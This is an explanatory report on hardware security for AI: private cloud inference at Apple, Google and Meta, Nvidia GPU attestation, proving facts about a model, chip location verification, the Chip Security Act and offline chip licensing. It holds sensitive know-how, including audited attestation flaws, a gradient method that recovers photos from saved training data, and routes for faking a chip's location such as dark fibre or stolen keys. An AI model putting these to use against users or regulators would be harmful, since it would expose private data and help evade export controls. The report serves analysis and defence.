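PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company built its new generation of models with technology behind Google's Gemini models.

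Apple kept sole control over which software its devices accept. It also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation by roots of trust from at least two independent manufacturers. Not all the protections were ready at the announcement, and Apple planned to add the rest during a summer preview, with an updated security guide and a research programme later in the year.

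Two roots of trust make it harder for a single company to fake an attestation. But users now also depend on more companies and supply chains, and on chips that are sold for other companies' data centres and have physical weaknesses.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. In Apple's PCC, the phone compares a server's measurements with the public log, whereas in Google's system it relies on a fixed encryption key. A central Google service called Borg Prime controls which servers may use that key. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days auditing Google's system. They concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because whoever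 designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data.

The audit also found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of their requests. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google called the risk low because so many people use the system at once. Google published hashes of its server programs at launch but left wider inspection for later. It described the external audit as a first step towards deeper independent checks.

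In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for Private AI Compute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes it as a way to give assistants continuity across a person's devices. That would be useful, but Google would have to protect the stored data indefinitely, whereas Apple promises to delete everything from its servers, which leaves nothing to leak later. In November, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* also reported on Google's first TPU system built for confidential computing.

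Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their encrypted messages, for instance to summarise a long conversation. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that any attempt to weaken the protection will either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) notes that Cloudflare maintains the transparency log, which is an advantage over Meta keeping the log itself. According to AI CERTs, the service was running Meta's Muse Spark model by May 2026.

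Meta commissioned two audits, which found 49 weaknesses in total, as heise online's *Writing Help* reports. NCC Group found 21 in 115 person-days, and the security firm Trail of Bits found 28. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) rates eight of its findings as high severity. In one case, the server loaded configuration files after taking its measurement, so a malicious employee could have changed the server's behavior without changing the attestation. In another, the attestation lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one server could have reused its report indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partially fixed four, and explained why it left eight minor ones.

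Apple's start-up flaw and Meta's configuration flaw both arose because a measurement covers only what its designers chose to include, and data outside it can still change how the software behaves. Better engineering can close such gaps, as both companies' fixes show.

### Approved software can still misuse data

Better engineering does not help if the approved program does something users would object to. Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small model of this problem in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, using Apple Reference Image as their example. This feature uses PCC to certify that a photo came from a real iPhone camera, which requires PCC to process the raw photo.

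The researchers wrote two server programs. One processed a photo and kept nothing, while the other did the same job but secretly saved information for training an AI model. Both programs were in the log of approved software. Across 27 photos, both passed every check and returned identical files. When they removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, which confirmed that the checks worked.

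The saved information took up about 48 kilobytes per photo and looked like ordinary training data, but it was effectively a copy of the picture. A simple neural network multiplies an image *x* by a set of weights *w* and adds a number *b*. Training calculates a gradient for each, which indicates how to adjust it. For a single image, the two gradients are related by

∇*w* = ∇*b* · *x*,

so dividing the first by the second gives back *x*. Husain and Nguyen recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of every photo almost perfectly.

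The experiment does not show that Apple does this, as Husain and Nguyen acknowledge. Their model also left out much of what would make this difficult. PCC allows only pre-approved types of logs to leave a server, and researchers could examine the dishonest program once Apple published it. But they would have to notice what the program was doing, and the attestation would not help them. Husain and Nguyen recommend explicitly banning learning from the photos, prohibiting permanent storage and outgoing connections unless independent auditors approve them, and having outsiders review the whole program.

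Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see the data PCC processes. That may well be true of its employees, but a program that Apple approves can read all of it. Apple also makes both the phone that checks the server and the software that does the checking. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design exceptional but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple answers that researchers can inspect the software and earn large rewards for finding faults. Such inspection makes cheating riskier for Apple, but users still have to trust the company and hope that enough capable people are looking.

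As with the hospital scan, none of these checks examine the user's purpose, so PCC would give a summary of stolen emails the same protection as any other summary. Its privacy features also make misuse harder to trace, because they are meant to stop Apple from linking a request to a person. Apple does limit how many requests a device can make, and its model has content filters.

Google's system also uses a separate program to check the model's answers against Google's policies before they leave the protected servers. A public log could show which version of that program ran, and researchers could test what it blocks, but Google would still write the policies.

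## Nvidia's confidential computing and proof of what a chip is running

Apple can decide which servers an iPhone trusts because it makes the phone and controls the software on the servers. Someone who rents an AI chip from a cloud company has no such control, and neither does a regulator who wants to check a chip in another country. Nvidia sells a more general solution, called confidential computing, in its data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). It lets a customer check a chip remotely before sending it data or a model, and then hide both from the machine's owner. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and B300).

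### How the chip proves its state

A GPU cannot do this alone, because an ordinary processor (CPU) gives it commands and feeds it data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies that the server needs an Intel or AMD CPU that can create a confidential virtual machine. Such a machine is a large trusted execution environment. It simulates a complete computer with its own operating system, and the rest of the server cannot read its memory. The customer's program runs there and uses the GPU for the heavy arithmetic.

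The proof starts with a private key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU as its root of trust. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets a stranger confirm that the chip is genuine. Proposals for checking a chip's location rely on the same private keys.

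Nvidia has published only outlines of what happens next. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) reconstructed much of the process on an H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components. When the GPU powers on, several small processors inside it start in a fixed order, and each runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the second key, so a verifier can trace any report to one chip and from there to Nvidia.

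The virtual machine and the GPU also set up an encrypted link, agreeing on a shared secret and deriving separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Data then crosses the server through a section of ordinary memory, where the machine's operator can see only the encrypted version. The data has to be readable inside the GPU, so a firewall keeps the operator out. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by scanning the addresses through which a server normally inspects a GPU's settings. About 8% of these addresses returned a value with the protection off, but only 0.02% did with it on. The researchers called on Nvidia to explain why the 1,042 locations that were still readable need to be accessible.

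Before sending anything secret, the customer needs attestation reports from both the GPU and the CPU. The GPU's report contains 64 records of items such as firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia. It shows that the chip and its firmware are genuine, but not which AI model the chip will run. The CPU's report traces back to Intel or AMD and identifies the software that started in the virtual machine, but that software might be sending its work to an unprotected GPU.

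Nvidia runs a service that checks both reports together. If both pass, the customer sends the virtual machine a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights (the numbers set during training). This check normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down later requests.

Withholding the key is the only means of enforcement. A chip that fails the check keeps working, and its owner can still run any model they already have. Confidential mode is also optional. The system therefore constrains only people who need something the verifier can refuse to send.

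Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which commands and data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU. Some routes carried bookkeeping information unencrypted, so an operator could follow the sequence of certain commands and perhaps disturb it, but could not forge the commands' contents. They reported these weaknesses to Nvidia. They could not assess the route that carries most customer data and programs, because Nvidia does not publish the source code of the software that manages it. A verifier can confirm which version of that software is running but cannot read its source code, as with Apple's compiled programs.

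### From one chip to eight

A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, but for a while confidential computing generally worked on only one GPU at a time, a limit often given in older descriptions. Gu and colleagues could test only a single H100. Nvidia later let a single customer use eight Hopper GPUs together, but removed the encryption between them to improve performance. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only (Nvidia, 2025).

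Blackwell servers can now protect up to eight GPUs as a group and encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Yin and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* on a B300 server, whose owner can divide its GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. A protected pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and when two pairs ran at the same time, each could detect only its own GPUs. Software problems stopped the researchers from running computations on larger groups, but others have since run large models on eight protected B200s. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin system extends this protection to a whole rack.

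When GPUs are linked, the server's owner runs the program that configures the switches between them, and neither attestation report covers that program or the routes it sets. Yin and Wang conclude that customers still have to trust the owner with this configuration, which they don't have to do with a single GPU.

Eight GPUs can run many large models, but training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs spread over many servers. Confidential mode blocks the fast, direct transfers usually used to move data between GPUs in different servers, and there is little evidence yet on how well the slower alternative would work.

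### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most careful measurements. Each job ran twice on the same server, once with the protection and once without, with everything else unchanged. The rows below cover several models, so they give a range of performance losses rather than a strict comparison.

| Job on B200 GPUs | Speed lost |
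|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering requests, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, four GPUs, well configured | 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| The same eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and the delays arise where data and commands enter or leave it. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one widely used program sent about 185 commands for each step. The expected delay per step was therefore

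185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Encryption between GPUs slows their connection by 10 to 18%, which is harder to avoid. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

Other tests show the same gap between tuned and untuned software. Nvidia measured losses of 1% to 7.5% on a tuned B300 server, while Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% on the same type of GPU with default software. In one test, they recovered more than half of the loss by changing a single setting. Both outside teams work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, but they published unfavorable results too, and their explanations largely agree. For a well-run service that answers users' requests, speed is no longer a strong argument against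 requiring this protection. None of these tests examined whether the protection works, and Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume that it does.

### Proving facts about a model

Attestation is more useful to a regulator when the program it identifies is a test. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a company prove facts about a language model without handing it over. To prove to a regulator how a model scored on a safety test, the company runs the test in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, where approved software hashes the model, the test questions and the score. The CPU then signs a report that covers these hashes, the GPU's attestation and the identity of the approved software.

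The regulator can then confirm that this score came from this test on this model, while seeing only the model's hash. The system can produce a similar report when the model answers a user. Comparing the hashes in the two reports would show whether the company tested one model and deployed another.

Proving which data went into training is harder. A big dataset may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads it piece by piece from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and the machine's owner could swap some pieces along the way. The researchers needed a fingerprint that would not depend on the reading order. Their software hashes each record *d* together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results:

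*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*), modulo a large prime number.

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so reading the records in random order leaves *H* unchanged. Replacing or moving a record changes *H*, because the software hashes each record together with its position.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel server with one H100. With the data on disk, the extra work took 5.6% of the total time when they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It took at most 2.3% when they trained larger models further, and up to 11% when they ran a standard knowledge test. Proving a single answer roughly tripled the time for the largest model they tried, mostly because the software had to hash the whole model first. Over a session of 50 prompts, the extra time fell to between 4% and 11%. These figures don't include the overhead of the confidential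 virtual machine.

The researchers also used a verification program to prove that an attacker could not forge or replay a report under the rules of their protocol. The proof assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and it does not cover physical attacks, indirect leaks such as timing, or the quality of the test. A model could therefore genuinely pass a test that misses its most dangerous ability.

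### Leasing a model without giving it away

The same tools could let a developer lend out a model and keep some control over it. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated this with a model owned by one party and run on another's machines. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a design in which the borrower can use the model but cannot copy its weights. The software reports to the owner how much computing the borrower does, and the owner can shut the model down. The institute suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way.

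The demonstration showed that the parts could work together, but it ran on Intel CPUs, which are slow for this purpose. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it was not necessarily deployable yet, because of its performance and the need for countermeasures against certain hardware attacks. The institute's account gives no figures for speed or resistance to attack. The later GPU results suggest that speed is now the smaller problem.

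The owner could use the off-switch against a borrower planning a cyberattack, or against a hospital in a dispute over payment. The arrangement also depends on protecting the weights from someone who has the machine in their own building.

### What physical access changes

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used cheap equipment to undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that this also broke attestation for Nvidia GPUs that depend on those processors.

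In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about one of these findings, Intel repeats that its protection does not cover such attacks. AMD took the same position. Nvidia's threat model does include some physical interference. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the GPU should withstand an operator who taps its connection to the CPU or removes the GPU from the server, but not one who opens the chip's packaging.

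This position is reasonable for the product's main market. A bank that rents GPUs from a large cloud company worries mostly about hackers and rogue administrators, and can rely on the company's guards and locks to keep strangers away from the hardware. The position is much less reassuring for a leased model or an arms-control treaty, because the party suspected of cheating may own the building where the chips are kept.

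Most of the proposed remedies try to establish who has physical control of the machine. An ordinary attestation report shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is, so an attacker could run approved software at home and pretend that it was in a data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second root of trust, a separate security chip that the cloud provider certifies. Its protocol links the chip's evidence to the processor's so that both have to come from the same machine. The prototype used Intel servers at Google Cloud. The approach relies on the assumption that a cloud provider would not attack its own hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

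In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes a simpler endorsement. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing its CPU's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation evidence. This check adds about 5 milliseconds, while getting a report from a separate security chip takes hundreds. Intel already ships a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review of the main cloud companies, found that Microsoft signed such a statement for its confidential virtual machines but Google did not yet.

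These endorsements help only if the verifier trusts the guard. A treaty between rivals would need an inspector or a jointly guarded site to provide the signature, or an enclosure that reacts when someone opens it. Guards also offer no protection from their own government. The same review notes that US authorities can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it to tell the customer, and speculates that they could also obtain keys from chipmakers.

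Redesigning the memory encryption would address the weakness itself. Sakurai explains that this requires changing the processor's hardware, so a software update cannot repair machines already in use. An earlier Intel technology for consumer PCs resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

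### Which adversaries it withstands

The guarantee currently suits a customer who trusts whoever controls physical access to the server but not everyone who can log in to it. It should protect against other customers, intruders from the internet and a cloud administrator working remotely, as long as nobody finds a serious bug. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the Intel and AMD protections that the GPU depends on. The guarantee does not reliably protect against an owner who is willing to tamper with the server. It cannot protect against Nvidia, Intel or AMD, since it depends on their keys and signatures, or against a government that can compel them to help. Any owner can also switch the machine off, because the protection covers secrecy and correctness but not availability.

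Like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, confidential mode protects even a customer who intends harm, and it hides the program from a cloud company that might otherwise notice the misuse. To prevent such misuse, someone would have to decide which programs should receive the key, and the customer would have to need the key.

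## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

The secret key that Nvidia fuses into each data-centre chip can also help show where the chip is. Export controls depend on knowing a chip's location, because a smuggler can buy a chip where the sale is legal and ship it where it isn't. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the US Congress seemed close to passing in December 2026, would make exporters check for such diversion.

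### How a delay limits distance

GPS is an unreliable way to check where a chip is, because the chip's owner can fake the signals and they are weak inside data centres. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cite a demonstration of faked GPS signals that cost about $200. They therefore prefer to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

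Their method uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time to travel one way, so the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

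*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 5 = 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because some of the delay comes from signing the number, from queues in network equipment and from cables that don't run straight.

Brass and Aarne apply the method to real network delays in Japan and China, assuming the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. A message from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 4,848 km of Osaka. The regulator cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

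The 933 km circle around Osaka also includes Seoul, so this landmark alone cannot confirm that the chip is in Japan. A second landmark in Tokyo could confirm it if the chip responded within 2 milliseconds, because the chip would then have to be within 200 km of Tokyo. Each extra landmark adds a circle, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

A short delay can prove that a chip is near a landmark because signals have a maximum speed, but a long delay cannot prove that it is far away because they have no minimum speed. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An owner can also delay a reply on purpose. Regulators would therefore put landmarks in or near permitted countries and ask each chip to show that it is close to one.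 A failure would justify further questions but would not prove smuggling. Slowing the replies would not help a smuggler much. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that this could widen the possible area to the entire globe, which would itself look suspicious.

The result also depends on the assumed signal speed. Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so a radio or laser link could in principle exceed a limit based on fibre. Using the higher speed closes this loophole but makes every circle 50% wider. The Tokyo chip's circle would grow to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. After some rough experiments, Brass and Aarne expect that the stricter test might fail to clear properly located chips more than half the time.

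A later implementation memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes making the circles smaller instead. The landmarks first measure the delays between one another, which shows how fast the local network usually is. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result. The memo cites tests that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

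This calibration assumes that the chip is using the ordinary internet. An owner could rent dark fibre, which is spare cable without other people's traffic, so that the chip replies faster than the calibration predicts and seems closer to the landmarks than it is. Anyone who can afford a large AI cluster could afford such a line. Brass and Aarne estimate that one between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

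### What it would cost, and which chips it would miss

Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks at most would be enough for the whole world if the goal is only to show that chips are outside restricted countries. They very tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, fifty servers would cost $375,000 to $1.1 million over three years, which roughly fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years. That is cheap for a global system, but it leaves out the cost of investigators to follow up the alarms.

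Chips already on the market could probably take part after a software or firmware update. According to the memo, most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay the messages. That processor must not be able to copy the AI chip's key, or it could sign replies without the chip. The owner also has to let the landmarks' messages through the firewall.

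A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when it is convenient to steal or divert them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong.

A chip that doesn't respond is harder to interpret. It might be in Shanghai, it might be broken, or its owner might keep it offline for security. If regulators ignore missing responses, smugglers can disconnect their chips to avoid detection, but if regulators punish every missing response, they will also punish lawful owners. The memo proposes requiring owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, and flagging a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. A central registry of where every chip should be would make gaps easier to notice.

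The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. With a stolen key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer the landmarks while the chip ran in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

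A smuggler with one chip and a good laboratory might therefore be able to fake its location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues that a large data centre would have to do this for many thousands of chips. That argument seems right for methods that require work on each chip, but it is less convincing for a fast cable, which a whole building can share.

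### The bill and its deadlines

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. He also drafted a version for that year's defence bill, without success. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered the measure again as an amendment to the next defence bill.

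The Chip Security Act advanced much faster after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating for possible diversion of chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over the affair, which also led to a push for stricter controls in the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to be included in the bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day that negotiators had changed the act very little. They had not yet released the final bill, and Congress still had to vote on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

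The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the June text. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a physical measure or a feature of software, firmware or hardware. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site. It could accept periodic statements from a US company, or another company it considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for. These "attestations", as the bill calls them, are promises made by people rather than signed reports from hardware. The department could also require the delay checks described above, with a trusted landmark server. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also let the department accept other mechanisms of its choice.

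The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the bill could become law and work as intended without any chip responding to a landmark server. Inspections might work better in some places, since they can find chips that are switched off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would let owners move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is fair, although the bill's wording does not rule out unannounced inspections.

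The June text sets these deadlines, with dates that assume enactment in mid-December 2026:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days (July 2027) | Must tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days (September 2027) | Must publish draft rules |
| One year (December 2027) | Must issue final rules and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| Two years (December 2028) | Must assess whether better mechanisms are needed, then repeat this annually for three years |
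| Two years after an assessment (late 2030 for the first one) | May require the better mechanisms |

The original bill set shorter deadlines. Rehman notes that it allowed only 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the assessment, and that it obliged the department to require any improvements it found appropriate. The reporting duty also seems to have weakened. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rules had to make companies report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when someone had tampered with it, whereas in the June text the rules "may" include this requirement.

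The requirement covers only exported chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it leaves out phones, laptops and chips inside the United States. The bill does not direct the department to require changes to a chip's hardware or a remote off-switch. The department may choose to keep a record of each chip's location and user, which could serve as the registry that Brass and Aarne want. It can also waive the requirements if they would harm both US competitiveness and national security, and if its other export powers could not solve the problem.

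### What Nvidia says it can do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former particle physicist, said Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

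Other evidence supports Foster's account, which is second-hand and comes from someone who wants the bill to pass. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report from two sources that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, cites working prototypes on the H100 and quotes Nvidia as saying software checks are "technically feasible to develop".

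Trade associations want a demonstration at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, since they also oppose the deployment that would provide that demonstration. The associations have a point, because a prototype on a few H100s provides little evidence of how often a worldwide system would flag lawful owners. That is a reason to start with trials and mild penalties, but it does not show that tracking is infeasible.

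In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, with Huang about to face questions in Congress, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

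The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a substantial test but a small share of the total. Senator Elizabeth Warren says in the Hendrix (2026) transcript of Huang's Senate testimony that Nvidia sold nearly a million advanced chips to China alone. The announcement makes it harder for the industry to argue that nobody can track chips at scale, but it does not show how well the tool would work against a customer trying to deceive it, as a smuggler would.

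The need for tracking is also in dispute. In October Nvidia said that the known diversion of controlled US products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). But known diversion is a poor measure of total diversion when the controls include no way to detect it.

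### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that tracking could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, which had a government back door. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that attackers could target the tracking feature itself and that the tracking results would expose sensitive sites.

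The Clipper comparison is strained because a back door gives somebody access to private data, whereas a chip can sign a random number without revealing anything about its work or accepting commands. Brass and Aarne add that the owner decides whether to prove a location, so nobody can monitor the chip unilaterally, but this is less reassuring once the law requires the owner to respond. Hoefer's concern about sensitive sites is stronger. A circle hundreds of kilometres wide reveals little about a data centre, but a government database with the location and user of every exported chip would be a valuable target for spies. Under the June text, the department must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms.

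Hoefer also argues that honest companies would bear most of the cost while smugglers hid behind intermediaries. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra employees, which is a small team to supervise chips around the world. The office expects the private cost to stay below $214 million a year, but it does not count conditions on export licences as a mandate, so this estimate leaves out much of what exporters would have to do.

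Supporters answer that the realistic alternative is worse for business. The Center for AI Safety argues that without a way to check locations, regulators have to choose between broad restrictions and a higher risk of smuggling. Reliable tracking could make it easier for lawful buyers in countries with a smuggling problem to get chips, and the June text asks the department to recommend where it could relax controls for chips with a mechanism. Whether buyers would accept tracking in exchange for easier access is uncertain. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free".

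Location checks cannot prevent rented access. A Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the checks will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. At the Senate hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The implementation memo acknowledges that such access is outside its scope, and supporters of the bill rely on other measures to address it, including a November 2026 US rule that requires licences for large-scale remote access. Those measures depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, which location checks cannot establish.

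### What location says about use

Export controls use a chip's location as a proxy for who controls it and what they will do with it. The proxy is useful when the worry is that a particular government will seize or direct the chips on its territory, but it is much weaker inside a permitted country. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location report would be the same in both cases.

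Better precision would not help much. A location accurate to 100 km can't distinguish a hospital from a weapons laboratory in the same city. An exact street address could, but only if someone already knew what each building was for, and the hospital's chips could still be working for the laboratory over a network. If the goal is human wellbeing, the rule also gets some cases backwards, because a chip that reads scans in a Shanghai hospital would fail the check and one that designs weapons in a permitted country would pass.

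## Chips that stop working without a licence

A location check can show that a chip is probably in the wrong country, but the chip keeps working there. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a current permit, so a smuggled one would soon run out. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed the scheme in January 2024. The same month, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) made a similar case for "operating licenses". (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

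The permit is a small signed file that grants a fixed amount of use. A meter in the chip counts that use, and once the grant is used up, the chip slows down or stops until its owner installs a new file. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, performance falls to 1% of normal, so an answer that took two seconds would take over three minutes. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no permanent connection, and its owner can carry the file into a data centre without internet access.

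O'Gara and colleagues list several things the meter could count, including energy, data moved to memory and uses of the arithmetic circuits. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, because they track time in use and every AI chip can count them. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days on an H100 running at a little under 2 billion cycles a second.

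### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand. Intel sold server processors with some features locked, including circuits that speed up encryption and compression, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Customers could unlock them with a single payment or pay according to use. Each licence key worked on only one processor, and Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists the error message for a key with the wrong processor's identity number.

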